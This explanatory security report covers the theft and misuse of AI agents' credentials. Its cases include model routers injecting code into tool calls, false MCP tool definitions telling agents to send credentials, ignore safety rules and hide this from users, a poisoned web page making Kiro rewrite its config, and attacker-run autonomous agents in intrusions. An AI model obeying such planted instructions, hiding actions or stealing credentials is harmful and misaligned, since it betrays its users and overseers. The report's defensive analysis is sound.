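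### Third-party model routers

Some developers deliberately send their agents' traffic through a model router, a third-party server that offers several providers' models at one address, often as a paid service. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how it works. The agent sends its request with a key that the router issued. The router picks one of its own accounts with the provider, adds that account's key and forwards the request. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, so the router can read every prompt, answer and tool result. A company's own LiteLLM gateway works in much the same way, but the company controls that server.

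In this arrangement the router uses its own provider key, so the user's key isn't at risk, but any secrets in the conversation are exposed. If the quality assurance engineer's assistant in NordLayer's case had used a router, the router's operator would have received the company's production passwords.

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested whether operators abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers on the shopping platforms Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), they planted AWS keys in their requests, and 17 routers touched the keys. Another router took cryptocurrency using a private key that the researchers had exposed. These 18 routers were about 4% of those tested. The stolen secrets imitated those of ordinary software, but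 a router could copy an agent's tool credentials just as easily.

The true share could be higher, because the study could detect only routers whose operators used the planted keys during the study. It would have missed a router that copied keys to sell a few months later. Results from cheap routers on informal marketplaces are also weak evidence about established companies that offer a similar service.

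Nine routers inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned. The agent runs such a call as if it came from the model, so the code can collect secrets that never appeared in the conversation. One of the nine was among the 28 paid routers and eight were among the 400 free ones, too few to tell whether paying makes a difference. Two routers adapted their behavior to avoid detection.

An agent has little chance of noticing the change. Crosley (2026) notes in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that the researchers found no major provider that signs its tool calls. A signature would let the agent check that a call came from the model unaltered. None of the four agent programs in the study, including Claude Code and Codex, made any such check.

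Liu and colleagues evaluated three user-side defenses: a filter that blocks any tool call its rules don't allow, a search for unusual responses, and a log that nobody can alter afterwards. The filter can stop some malicious commands, while the log mainly helps people investigate. None of the three keeps the router from reading the conversation. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) objects that lists of allowed commands and reviews by a second model both assume the response is the one the provider sent.

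*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running routers inside sealed hardware that would hide the traffic from the operator and prove which program is running. Until routers offer that, a developer can avoid the risk by connecting to the provider directly.

### False tool definitions

An MCP server can also deliver an attacker's text. At the start of a session, the agent requests a list of the server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, required inputs and free-text description. CYFIRMA's *Exploitation of Model Context Protocol in Agentic AI Deployments* explains that the model reads these descriptions in the same way as a user's instructions. Anyone who can change a description can therefore try to instruct every agent that connects to the server.

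In August 2026, an intruder on one of Amazon's decoy MCP servers tried to upload false tool definitions containing instructions for agents to send their credentials to an outside server, write a ransomware script or ignore their safety rules. One instruction was not to show the message to the user. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that the intruder never registered the definitions on the server and that Amazon saw no agent use them.

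Computertrends adds that Amazon thinks the intruder was only testing the technique. The intruder deleted the files afterwards and had put the recovery key into the sample ransomware. The episode is evidence that attackers are interested in false tool definitions, but no credential was at risk.

### Why refusals are not enough

Developers train models to refuse requests to reveal secrets, which stops many simple attempts. But the model has to recognize both the secret and the purpose of the request, and an attacker can disguise either one, as Microsoft did with its supposed compliance review. The model also can't refuse every request that involves a credential, because the owner may have a good reason to ask why a login is failing.

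Attackers can also keep trying until an attack works. If a model refuses 99% of hostile requests and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Opening issues on a public repository is one free way to make those attempts. The security firm Intezer hid instructions on a web page and needed only one or two tries to get Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to follow them. Sometimes Kiro just summarized the page. When it followed the instructions, it added a malicious MCP server to its own configuration and started it with the developer's privileges, which would have been enough to steal credentials.

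The Hacker News' *AWS Kiro Flaw Let a Poisoned Web Page Rewrite Its Config* (2026) reports that Kiro sometimes asked the developer to approve the new configuration, which should have caught the attack, but loaded it whatever the developer clicked. Amazon has since fixed the flaw.

Some attacks bypass the model, so it has no chance to refuse. In August 2026, two researchers showed that agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel didn't always check that a tool call had come from the model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) explains that a logged-in user of AgentCore could put a forged call in the last message of a request, and the software would run it without involving the model. All three companies released fixes. The attacks had different requirements, and the one on Vercel's software worked only if the attacker already had code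 running in the agent's sandbox. In each case the attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed.

Limits outside the model hold even when an attacker controls what the agent does. Amazon recommends that the services behind an agent check the rights of the person making the request. In its example, a salesperson and an accountant use the same agent, but the customer database returns only the records each is allowed to see. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) quotes Amazon's description of the agent as "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". These checks limit the data the agent can reach, but an attacker could still steal a credential that the agent can read.

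*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping credentials out of the model's context. A credential broker is a trusted component that adds the key to a request after it has left the agent. The agent then has no key to give away, although an attacker may still be able to misuse the agent's tools.

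## What happens when a company holding tokens for many agents is breached?

Many businesses subscribe to a hosted agent service, which stores the credentials its agents need to work in each customer's systems. Someone who breaks into that service can copy all its customers' credentials at once and use them to enter hundreds of organizations without having to break into each one separately.

### Why tokens pile up at agent services

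Suppose the bicycle wholesaler retires its office computer and subscribes to a startup's hosted agent. The sales manager approves the connection on Salesforce's own page, as before, but Salesforce now issues the tokens to the startup. According to Agarwal, of the security company Averlon, such a service stores the tokens on its servers so it can act on the user's behalf. The agent also works while the sales manager's laptop is off, so the tokens can't stay there. If 500 businesses each connect a customer database, a mailbox and a code host, the startup holds tokens for 1,500 connections.

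The startup has to send Salesforce the actual token, so it must store each token in a form it can recover. A website can protect its users' passwords better because it only has to check whether a typed password is correct. It can store a scrambled version from which a good password is impractical to recover. The startup can encrypt its tokens, but its software needs the key to decrypt them, so an intruder who controls that software can usually decrypt them too. The intruder may also find the secret that the startup's application must send Salesforce along with a refresh token.

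Salesforce would have trouble noticing the theft because the stolen tokens belong to an application the customer approved, and such applications often read a lot of data.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, talks with visitors on companies' websites. Customers could connect Drift to their Salesforce databases, and in August 2025 a thief used the OAuth tokens for these connections to copy data from hundreds of companies.

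The break-in had begun about five months earlier. Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant's final summary adds that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and stole secrets from environment variables. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

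The intruder may have used the secrets from the environment variables to get into the AWS environment, but Salesloft's notices don't confirm this. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, and the final summary doesn't either. A 2026 breach at Klue, which sells software for tracking competitors, also involved GitHub. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that the attacker used a GitHub credential stolen earlier, in an incident that affected Klue's connections to other companies' services.

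*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, describes how the thief used the tokens between August 8 and at least August 18. The thief counted the records of each type, such as accounts, users and support cases, and exported large volumes of them. The thief then searched the copies for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google's researchers concluded that the thief mainly wanted more credentials.

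A customer database can contain credentials because people paste them into requests for help. Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its website, published a timeline of the theft of its own data. The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce data on August 12 and spent parts of the next two days learning how the company handled support cases and how many requests Salesforce would allow. On August 17, the thief switched to another server, copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed these events from the remaining logs.

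When Cloudflare searched the same text, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had included even though Cloudflare doesn't ask for credentials in support cases. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them. Cloudflare did not link any of them to agents. The thief had used a chat agent's credential to reach secrets that probably belonged to ordinary software, and whose owners may never have heard of Drift.

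The thief may already have been using data stolen from one victim to attack another. On August 9, three days before the first login at Cloudflare, the thief tested a Cloudflare customer's API token, which was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests another Drift customer as one possible source.

### How far the Drift theft reached

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on August 20. Three days later, Cloudflare learned that it was a victim. Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that the incident had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for the Drift Email feature and had used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

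The software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected. It investigated anyway and found that its Salesforce data was safe but that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts. Google now advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as possibly stolen. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

In August, Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organizations. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed an impact, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Many victims of such a theft never announce it, so the lower number doesn't suggest that Google exaggerated. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) both reported hundreds of affected organizations. Palo Alto Networks itself lost business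 contacts, sales information and basic support data. Neither Google's count nor the count of confirmed victims seems to include the victims' own customers, such as the owners of the 104 Cloudflare tokens.

The cleanup depended on the type of credential. Salesloft could cancel all the affected OAuth tokens by replacing the keys that identified its application. But customers who had given Drift an API key for another service had to revoke it themselves at that service.

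### From Context.ai to Vercel: what the companies confirmed

The companies in the Drift case had chosen to use the service that lost their tokens, but Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, was not a customer of the company that lost a Vercel token.

Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) explains how the token was created. In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, where people work with agents on presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, so the token was a credential for an agent to act in other applications.

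In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, informed the one affected customer it had identified, and shut the product down. Shutting down a product does not cancel its users' OAuth tokens at Google. Context.ai concluded only in April, after Vercel supplied information, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens.

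According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and went from there into Vercel's systems. There the attacker listed and decrypted environment variables that Vercel stored for its customers. Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19.

Vercel stored variables that customers had marked as "sensitive" in a form that nobody could read back, and it found no evidence that the attacker had accessed them. The other variables were encrypted too, but Vercel's systems could decrypt them. Marking a variable was optional, so many developers may have left secrets without this protection. Vercel has since made "sensitive" the default for new variables, according to The Hacker News (2026).

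Most of the exposed secrets probably belonged to ordinary software, though such variables often include keys for model providers. Vercel has not said how many customers were affected. It first described them as a limited subset and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also warned that the attack on Context.ai could affect hundreds of users at many other organizations.

Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the Google account into its systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests a shared login, credentials found in email or documents, or another connected tool. CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Vercel declined to answer reporters' questions and that each company partly blamed the other. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai, while Context.ai said that Vercel's settings appeared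 to have let an employee grant such broad access. They can both be right, because the attacker needed the break-in at Context.ai to get the token, and the token was so useful because one employee could give an outside product wide access to a company account.

### What outside researchers inferred about the Vercel case

The most widely repeated explanation of how the attack began comes from a third party, Hudson Rock. Its *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026) reports that the Lumma infostealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen credentials included logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock considers it "highly probable" that this infection let the attacker in, mainly because its database contains no other infection at Context.ai.

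Hudson Rock has the stolen data, which is good evidence of the infection, but its evidence that the infection led to the break-in is weaker. The attacker could have used credentials from another infection that isn't in Hudson Rock's database, or entered without malware. The services that Hudson Rock names don't include AWS, where Context.ai found the intruder, so the attacker would have needed at least one more step. Hudson Rock also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells warnings about stolen credentials and argues that an early warning would have prevented the breach.

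Hudson Rock also points out that the employee belonged to a Vercel team named "context-inc", apparently the account Context.ai used as a customer of Vercel's hosting. Access to a customer account doesn't explain how someone entered Vercel's internal systems, and Vercel describes a different route.

Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the link between the infection and the break-in unconfirmed. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but Context.ai's April 19 statement doesn't mention malware.

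Several other details are also uncertain:

- OX Security, another security firm, says the employee installed Context.ai's browser extension and signed in to it with a work account. Google had removed the extension from its store in March, but neither company's statement mentions it.
- Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters claimed the attack and offered the data for $2 million. Austin Larsen of Google thinks this was probably an imposter.
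- Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers' work. He based this on their speed and their knowledge of Vercel, but an ordinary script can also list variables very quickly.

A Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on April 10 about a leaked key that he said existed only at Vercel. If he was right, at least one stolen secret was circulating nine days before Vercel told its customers to replace theirs. Trend Micro stresses that this is a single report. Vercel also found several customer accounts that had been compromised by a separate route, so the key may have leaked in another way. The key was for a model provider, and no evidence shows whether an agent used it.

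### Moltbook's 1.5 million agent keys

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives each agent an API key for posting, commenting and sending messages. In January 2026, researchers found that anyone could read these keys.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that, within minutes of opening the site, researchers found a key for Moltbook's database in the code sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is normally harmless because separate rules in Supabase, Moltbook's database service, limit which data each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the key gave full access to the database. Fortune (2026) adds that visitors did not have to log in.

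Moltbook's database contained keys for 1.5 million agents, and a stranger could have used any key to post as its agent. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each, because Moltbook did nothing to stop people from registering agents in bulk. A stolen key only let a thief impersonate an agent on the network and did not give access to the owner's mailbox or computer.

Moltbook's database held 4,060 private conversations between agents, and a few of them contained OpenAI keys in plain text. Moltbook had never asked for these keys and had no list of them, so it could not easily have told the owners which ones to replace.

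The Wiz researchers could also change other people's posts, though they tested this only with a harmless change. Agents read posts on Moltbook, so an attacker could have added a prompt injection to a popular post to try to make thousands of agents reveal credentials for other services.

Moltbook fixed the database just over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The fix took four rounds because the researchers kept finding more exposed data. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same mistake, so others could have found it too. Wiz reports no malicious use.

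### Smithery and Braintrust

Smithery hosts MCP servers for developers who don't want to run their own. In June 2025, GitGuardian discovered that Smithery did not properly check a setting in the projects that developers submitted, so a malicious project could read files on the machine that prepared the servers. One file contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran the servers.

Smithery apparently needed this token only to store packaged software, but the token also let its holder run commands on every machine in Smithery's Fly.io account. The account contained 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. GitGuardian recorded the traffic to one server and saw a user's key for a web search service in a request. An attacker could have recorded traffic to the other servers too and collected the credentials that agents sent for their tools, even if the servers never saved them.

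GitGuardian thinks an attacker could have stolen the secrets of thousands of users this way, but found no evidence that anyone did. Smithery replaced the token one day after the report and completed the fix the next day.

The breach at Braintrust in May 2026 exposed keys for model accounts. Braintrust sells a service for testing and monitoring AI applications, where customers can store their model provider keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that intruders entered one of the company's AWS accounts, which probably gave them access to the keys. Braintrust confirmed that one customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious spikes in their AI usage. The spikes fit LLMjacking, but the company had not confirmed that stolen keys caused them.

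Braintrust said in a notice, quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, that it had locked the account and replaced its own internal secrets. It could only advise customers to replace their provider keys, as Salesloft had advised its customers to do with API keys. Some of the applications that used those provider keys may have been agents, but this isn't stated in the reports.

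### How much pooling adds to the risk

| Case | Who held the credentials | What they permitted | How many parties were exposed | How the theft or flaw came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 2025 | Salesloft | Reading customers' Salesforce data and, in a few cases, email | Potentially over 700 organizations, plus some of their customers | Salesloft detected a problem 12 days after the first known exports |
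| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Context.ai | At Vercel, broad access to an employee's Google Workspace account | Potentially hundreds of Context.ai users, plus an undisclosed number of Vercel customers | Context.ai noticed the intruder in March, but learned of the token theft through Vercel in April |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Moltbook | Posting and sending messages as any agent | 1.5 million agents with 17,000 owners | Outside researchers found the flaw |
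| Smithery, 2025 | Smithery's servers, which received users' keys | Use of the services behind the MCP servers | Over 3,000 applications and potentially thousands of users | Outside researchers found the flaw |
| Braintrust, 2026 | Braintrust | Running AI models at customers' expense | One confirmed customer and three with suspicious usage | Braintrust received a report of suspicious behavior |

Keeping many tokens in one place does not necessarily increase the average number of thefts. Suppose 700 companies each keep their own token, and each has a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year. On average, seven companies lose a token each year. If one service holds all 700 tokens and also has a 1% chance of a breach each year, the average is still seven, but in most years there are no thefts, and about once a century all 700 companies lose their tokens.

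The two chances are probably not equal in practice. Attackers will work harder for 700 tokens than for one, and the Drift intruder spent months inside Salesloft's accounts before using the tokens. Data from many companies is also worth more to a thief than data from one, because one company's files may contain another's credentials. But a good service can afford better security than a small business can, and it can sometimes cancel every token in a day.

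Jaime Blasco, Nudge Security's technology chief, doubts that most agent services are this good. He told The Hacker News that they hold very broad permissions and are usually young companies without mature security programs. He also said that none of these attacks required a new AI technique. Nudge Security sells software for overseeing such connections, so it benefits from this view, but the cases mostly support him. The attackers and researchers used GitHub tokens, cloud accounts and a badly configured database, all familiar targets. But five cases can't show how often agent services are breached, because nobody has counted the services that kept their tokens safe.

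Customers can limit the damage by granting narrower permissions and refusing tokens that arrive from unexpected places. Salesloft published the IP addresses that Drift's genuine traffic came from and told customers to treat successful logins from any other address as suspect. In the Cloudflare breach, the thief logged in from servers rented from two cloud companies. Salesforce would have rejected those logins if Cloudflare had restricted Drift's credential to Drift's own addresses.

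A company can set such limits only for connections it knows about. The Vercel employee's sign-up created a connection to a product that Vercel had never bought. Google Workspace administrators can see which outside applications employees have connected and revoke those applications' access. After the breach, Wiz advised every organization to check that list for Context.ai, even if the organization had never been a Context.ai customer.

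## What can a thief do with an agent's credentials?

A thief with a stolen credential can do whatever the service allows the rightful holder to do. The bicycle wholesaler's office agent has credentials for four services, so a thief who copies them all gains four kinds of access. Each service records the thief's actions under a different name.

### The office agent's losses

Suppose malware copies the four credentials from the office computer on a Friday evening. It also records the command login, which is the password to the web page where staff give the agent instructions.

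| Stolen secret | What it permits | Name in the service's records | Other secrets it may lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider key | Running models at the wholesaler's expense | The office agent's key | Secrets in files stored in the same workspace |
| GitHub token | Copying and changing the ordering app | The programmer who created the token | Secrets in old commits and the build system |
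| OAuth grant to Salesforce | Copying the customer records that the sales manager can see | The sales manager, through the agent's application | Passwords that customers pasted into complaints |
| Browser session | Booking and redirecting freight | The wholesaler's account | Probably none |
| Command login | Everything the agent's tools allow | The same names as for the agent's normal work | Any secret the agent can read |

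The model key is the easiest credential to turn into money. If the agent normally makes 200 calls a day to the model at one cent each, the wholesaler pays $2 a day. If the thief sells access to the key and the buyers make 200,000 calls a day, the wholesaler owes about $5,000 by Monday morning. The provider's records would list all these calls under the office agent's key, so they would look like the agent's own.

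With the GitHub token, the thief could change a few lines of the ordering app so that it sends customers' card details to an outside server. GitHub would log the upload under the account of the programmer who created the token, because the agent has no GitHub account of its own. The author's name on the change is even weaker evidence of who made it, because Git accepts any name the sender enters.

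A thief can also use material from code repositories for blackmail. Mitchell describes attackers who broke into a company that generates media with AI, copied source code, prompts, skills and secrets, and used them for extortion.

A thief with the Salesforce grant can get the customer list, much as thieves did at hundreds of companies with tokens from Salesloft Drift. If the thief instead uses the command login to ask the agent for the list, Salesforce receives the agent's usual token from the agent's usual computer. Only the log of the wholesaler's own web page shows whose password the thief used.

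Sometimes a thief can collect secrets just by watching an agent work. Pellera (2026) describes a flaw in Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft sells for investigating faults in cloud systems. Any outsider who connected to its live channel could see every message, command and result, including credentials in plain text. The victim had no log of the connection. In the researchers' test environment, routine tasks revealed the credentials for deploying live web applications.

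### LLMjacking

Thieves were using stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency long before they used them to run language models. The security company Sysdig named the newer crime LLMjacking in 2024. Unit 42, which described the trade in August 2026, calls it token jacking. "Token" here means both the stolen credential and the small piece of text by which model providers bill.

Providers charge by the amount of text that goes into and comes out of a model. Many set no upper limit by default, because a limit could interrupt a customer's work, and they bill at the end of a period. A victim who doesn't monitor usage may first learn of the theft from the bill.

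The thief first tests the key with a simple call, as in the experiment that hrbrmstr described. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that, over five days in May 2026, most thieves who took its planted AWS keys tested them in under 90 seconds. This was a small blog's experiment with six operators, but it agrees with the other evidence that testing is automatic.

A thief can use a working key directly, as the ARTEX operators did to pay for further theft, or supply it to a reseller. Unit 42 calls these resellers "transfer stations". They work like the model routers that Liu and colleagues tested, and they often use stolen provider keys. Buyers pay for credits, and the station deducts the cost of each request.

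A station rotates the provider keys in its pool, so it can stay open after one victim revokes a key. The provider sees the station's requests under the victims' names and does not learn who the buyers are.

Many stations run on free gateway software, such as One API and New API, that companies also use for legitimate purposes. Columbus Post lists both among the programs that the ARTEX agents attacked. Some of the gateways the agents searched for keys may therefore have belonged to resellers.

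The stations advertise on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. One advertisement offered access to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, about five dollars. Many buyers are developers who want cheap access or live where the provider doesn't sell its models. Buyers also take risks, since a station can read their requests or substitute a weaker model.

Unit 42 argues that stations need stolen keys because nobody can profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount. That is plausible, but Unit 42 doesn't estimate how much of the supply is stolen. An operator might also resell trial credits or share one subscription among many buyers.

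Some buyers may want a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, a practice called distillation. Google says coordinated distillation campaigns against its models now occur regularly, some with more than 100 million prompts. It says the people behind them hide their identity with proxies, fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials.

Criminals can also use stolen access to run their own agents. On one of Amazon's decoys, an attacker ran a team of agents that guessed passwords, scanned for open ports and devised cryptocurrency frauds. Clubic reports that the agents shared their findings in a chat channel and discussed what to do next.

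Google found that the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand has grown faster than supply. The average could also have risen because sellers now offer more expensive accounts. Mitchell's report lists the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin alongside Gemini and Claude, but doesn't include prices or the number of sales.

Unit 42 says that transfer stations can generate tens of millions of calls a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees. In some cases it investigated, attackers added an exposed credential to a station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone stopped them. Victims usually have little chance of recovering the money.

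These cases are probably worse than average, because companies hire investigators for serious losses, and Unit 42's owner sells products to prevent such losses. Unit 42 says the stolen keys belonged to developers, but does not say how many of those keys were in use by agents.

### When the thief controls the whole account

A spending limit protects the owner of a stolen key as long as the key can't be used to change the limit. Attackers who take over a developer's account that has administrative rights can create new keys, turn on more models, remove the limit and switch off the alerts and logs. Brokers sell access to such accounts on criminal marketplaces, according to Unit 42.

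A tool credential can also give a thief this kind of control. In an intrusion that Google described, the attacker entered a company's cloud through an exposed GitHub token, then turned on AI services for businesses, installed software for accessing models, started new machines and requested a larger GPU quota. Mitchell doesn't report whether an agent had used the token. A company that considered only its model keys an LLMjacking risk would have overlooked the GitHub token.

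### The intruder on Amazon's decoy MCP server

Amazon recorded an entire intrusion on a decoy MCP server. One of the decoy's tools issued fake cloud credentials, like those a real server might hold for the agents it serves, and another ran commands. The intruder requested the list of tools and, according to Computertrends, correctly called the credential tool 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. The tools had no public documentation, so the intruder could not have studied them in advance.

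The visitor tested the credentials within ten seconds, then opened a second connection to the machine. In 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It created scheduled tasks to maintain its access, listed the fake account's storage areas and users, and requested a key for Amazon Bedrock. It also tried five methods of copying the data out, switching each time one failed.

Amazon judged with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing mistake. A fixed script could have worked as fast, but it could not have used tools its author had never seen. The timing also fits an agent. About a quarter of the actions came within half a second of the previous one, and the longest pauses lasted 30 to 68 seconds and came when the visitor changed strategy.

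These arguments are strong evidence against a person working by hand or a simple script, but a person could still have supervised an agent and advised it during the longer pauses. Amazon had built the decoy to hand out credentials, so the episode shows what an agent attempts after a theft but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds against a defended company.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarizes an experiment with another decoy MCP server, which required no login and which researchers ran between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 used the MCP protocol, and only 24 went on to exploit the server. Attackers later used three of the stolen credentials against a live AWS account, two of them to run models on Bedrock. Three cases are too few to establish what thieves usually want, but they are consistent with the demand for stolen model access.

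### Five minutes from a code search to a key store

In Microsoft's best-known case from November 2026, an attacker's AI agent searched public code on GitHub and found an ordinary application's client secret, which works like a password for a program. The agent used it to sign in to Microsoft's login service as the application's service principal. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store keys, passwords and certificates.

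Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes how the agent corrected an error without needing a person to read the error message or change the program. Its first batch of requests to the key store failed because they used the wrong version of the service's programming interface. About 28 seconds later, it sent requests with the correct version and the same secrets, and they worked.

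The five minutes began when the search started, not when the secret leaked, so the application's owner may have had months or years to revoke it. Infobae also stresses that the figure comes from one case and is not an average.

An attacker who has a valid secret can skip guessing passwords and avoid the warnings that guessing sets off. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, tried to guess passwords for Microsoft 365 accounts. The group caused more than 151,000 failed logins in one attack and needed almost three hours to gain privileged access.

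Reports disagree on whether the agent in the five-minute case ran on ARTEX, the free penetration testing program. Help Net Security presents the intrusion as part of a campaign built on ARTEX. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general and does not name ARTEX as the tool. Infobae describes Microsoft's report of November 5 as covering "tools such as ARTEX", and *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* paraphrases Microsoft similarly.

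That wording could also refer to another program. ARTEX is still the most likely candidate, since the report discusses attackers who were using it for this kind of search. The lesson for the victim is the same either way, because the leaked secret would have worked in any program.

Help Net Security reports that attackers used leaked secrets to get into other services and stole the contents of key stores, access keys for stored files and keys for AI services. The key stores made the theft much worse because each secret in them may open another service. A secret from ordinary software can therefore expose an agent's credentials if the company keeps both in one store and lets the same application read them.

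### Storm-3168 deletes a company's cloud resources

A thief can also use stolen credentials to delete a company's cloud resources. Microsoft's report *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes how an attacker used two compromised service principals to map and then delete resources in a company's Azure cloud. Storm-3168 is Microsoft's name for the attacker, also known as JADEPUFFER. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* points out that both service principals belonged to applications or automated services and that neither was created for an AI agent.

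The intrusion lasted 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). The attacker spent about 15.5 of those hours exploring with the first identity, making more than 300 successful lookups. Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure* reports that the attacker then used the second identity to list the virtual machines and resource groups in two subscriptions within five seconds.

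The attacker then used the second identity to inspect the settings of web applications, probably to find more credentials. The attacker also requested the keys of a storage account that did not exist. A language model may have invented the account name, or the name may have come from an outdated settings file. The mass deletions began immediately after this request failed.

Within 35 minutes, the attacker used the second identity to attempt more than 150 operations to destroy resources or collect credentials. In the busiest seven minutes, the attacker tried more than 100 times to delete storage accounts, and most of the targeted accounts were deleted. The attacker also deleted a key store, attacked the backups and retrieved access keys for other storage accounts. Microsoft considers this consistent with ransomware or extortion, in which the attacker copies the data, destroys the original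 and demands money.

The second identity had Azure's Contributor role, which lets its holder create, change and delete most resources. It also had similar roles for storage and databases. A thief who stole the credentials of any AI agent with the same roles would have the same power, even if the agent's owner only wanted it to write a weekly report.

Resource locks and the storage service's deletion protection stopped part of the attack. A resource lock blocks deletion until someone removes the lock. The Contributor role does not include the right to remove locks, which may explain why the locks stayed in place.

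The company's databases survived because the attacker's requests used an API version that the service did not support. The agent in the five-minute case, however, corrected the same type of error in 28 seconds.

Microsoft doesn't know how the attacker got the credentials. An employee of the victim had posted one identity's secret in a public GitHub issue. The employee later edited the message, but anyone could still read the secret in the edit history.

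Microsoft's evidence that AI agents ran the attack is mostly indirect and comes from the timing, the division of tasks and the overlapping use of several access tokens. These are good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can also delete storage accounts in parallel. Sysdig has better evidence from an earlier investigation of the same attacker, which found programs that contained reasoning in plain language and adapted after errors.

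### How one secret leads to others

A credential's permissions determine what damage a thief can do immediately, but they can also give indirect access to much more. Sysdig reconstructed a November 28, 2025, attack that began with AWS credentials in publicly accessible storage. The storage also held data for AI models, though Techzine's *Attackers exploit LLMs to gain admin rights in AWS* doesn't report that an agent used the credentials.

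The credentials lacked administrator rights, but they let the attacker edit a Lambda function, a small program that Amazon runs on demand. The function had much wider permissions than the user who could edit it. The attacker rewrote it to create access keys for an administrator and return them in its output, and had full control of the account in less than ten minutes.

The attacker then used 19 identities in the account and added a new administrator. After checking whether the company logged its use of models, the attacker ran several on Bedrock and started an expensive machine with graphics processors. Revoking the original credentials at that point would have left the attacker with all the others.

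A similar chain can cross several systems. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case at the security company Barracuda that started with an unused cloud key, which its owner could have deleted without breaking anything. The attack moved from one system and token to the next and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before anyone detected it.

Sometimes a thief needs only one broad credential to reach a whole account. Cloudflare investigated an attack in which the attackers obtained an API token connected to a compromised build system. The token covered a whole account, worked from any network address and had no request limit. Columbus Post reports that the attackers made about 400 requests to copy databases within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded.

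A thief may also be able to use a stolen application identity to create new credentials. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* cites the compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, which backs up other companies' data. The attacker tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems with the service's application identities. In some of these systems, Microsoft found new credentials and changed permissions. ConnectWise could disable its own connections but could not check what the attacker had left behind at each customer.

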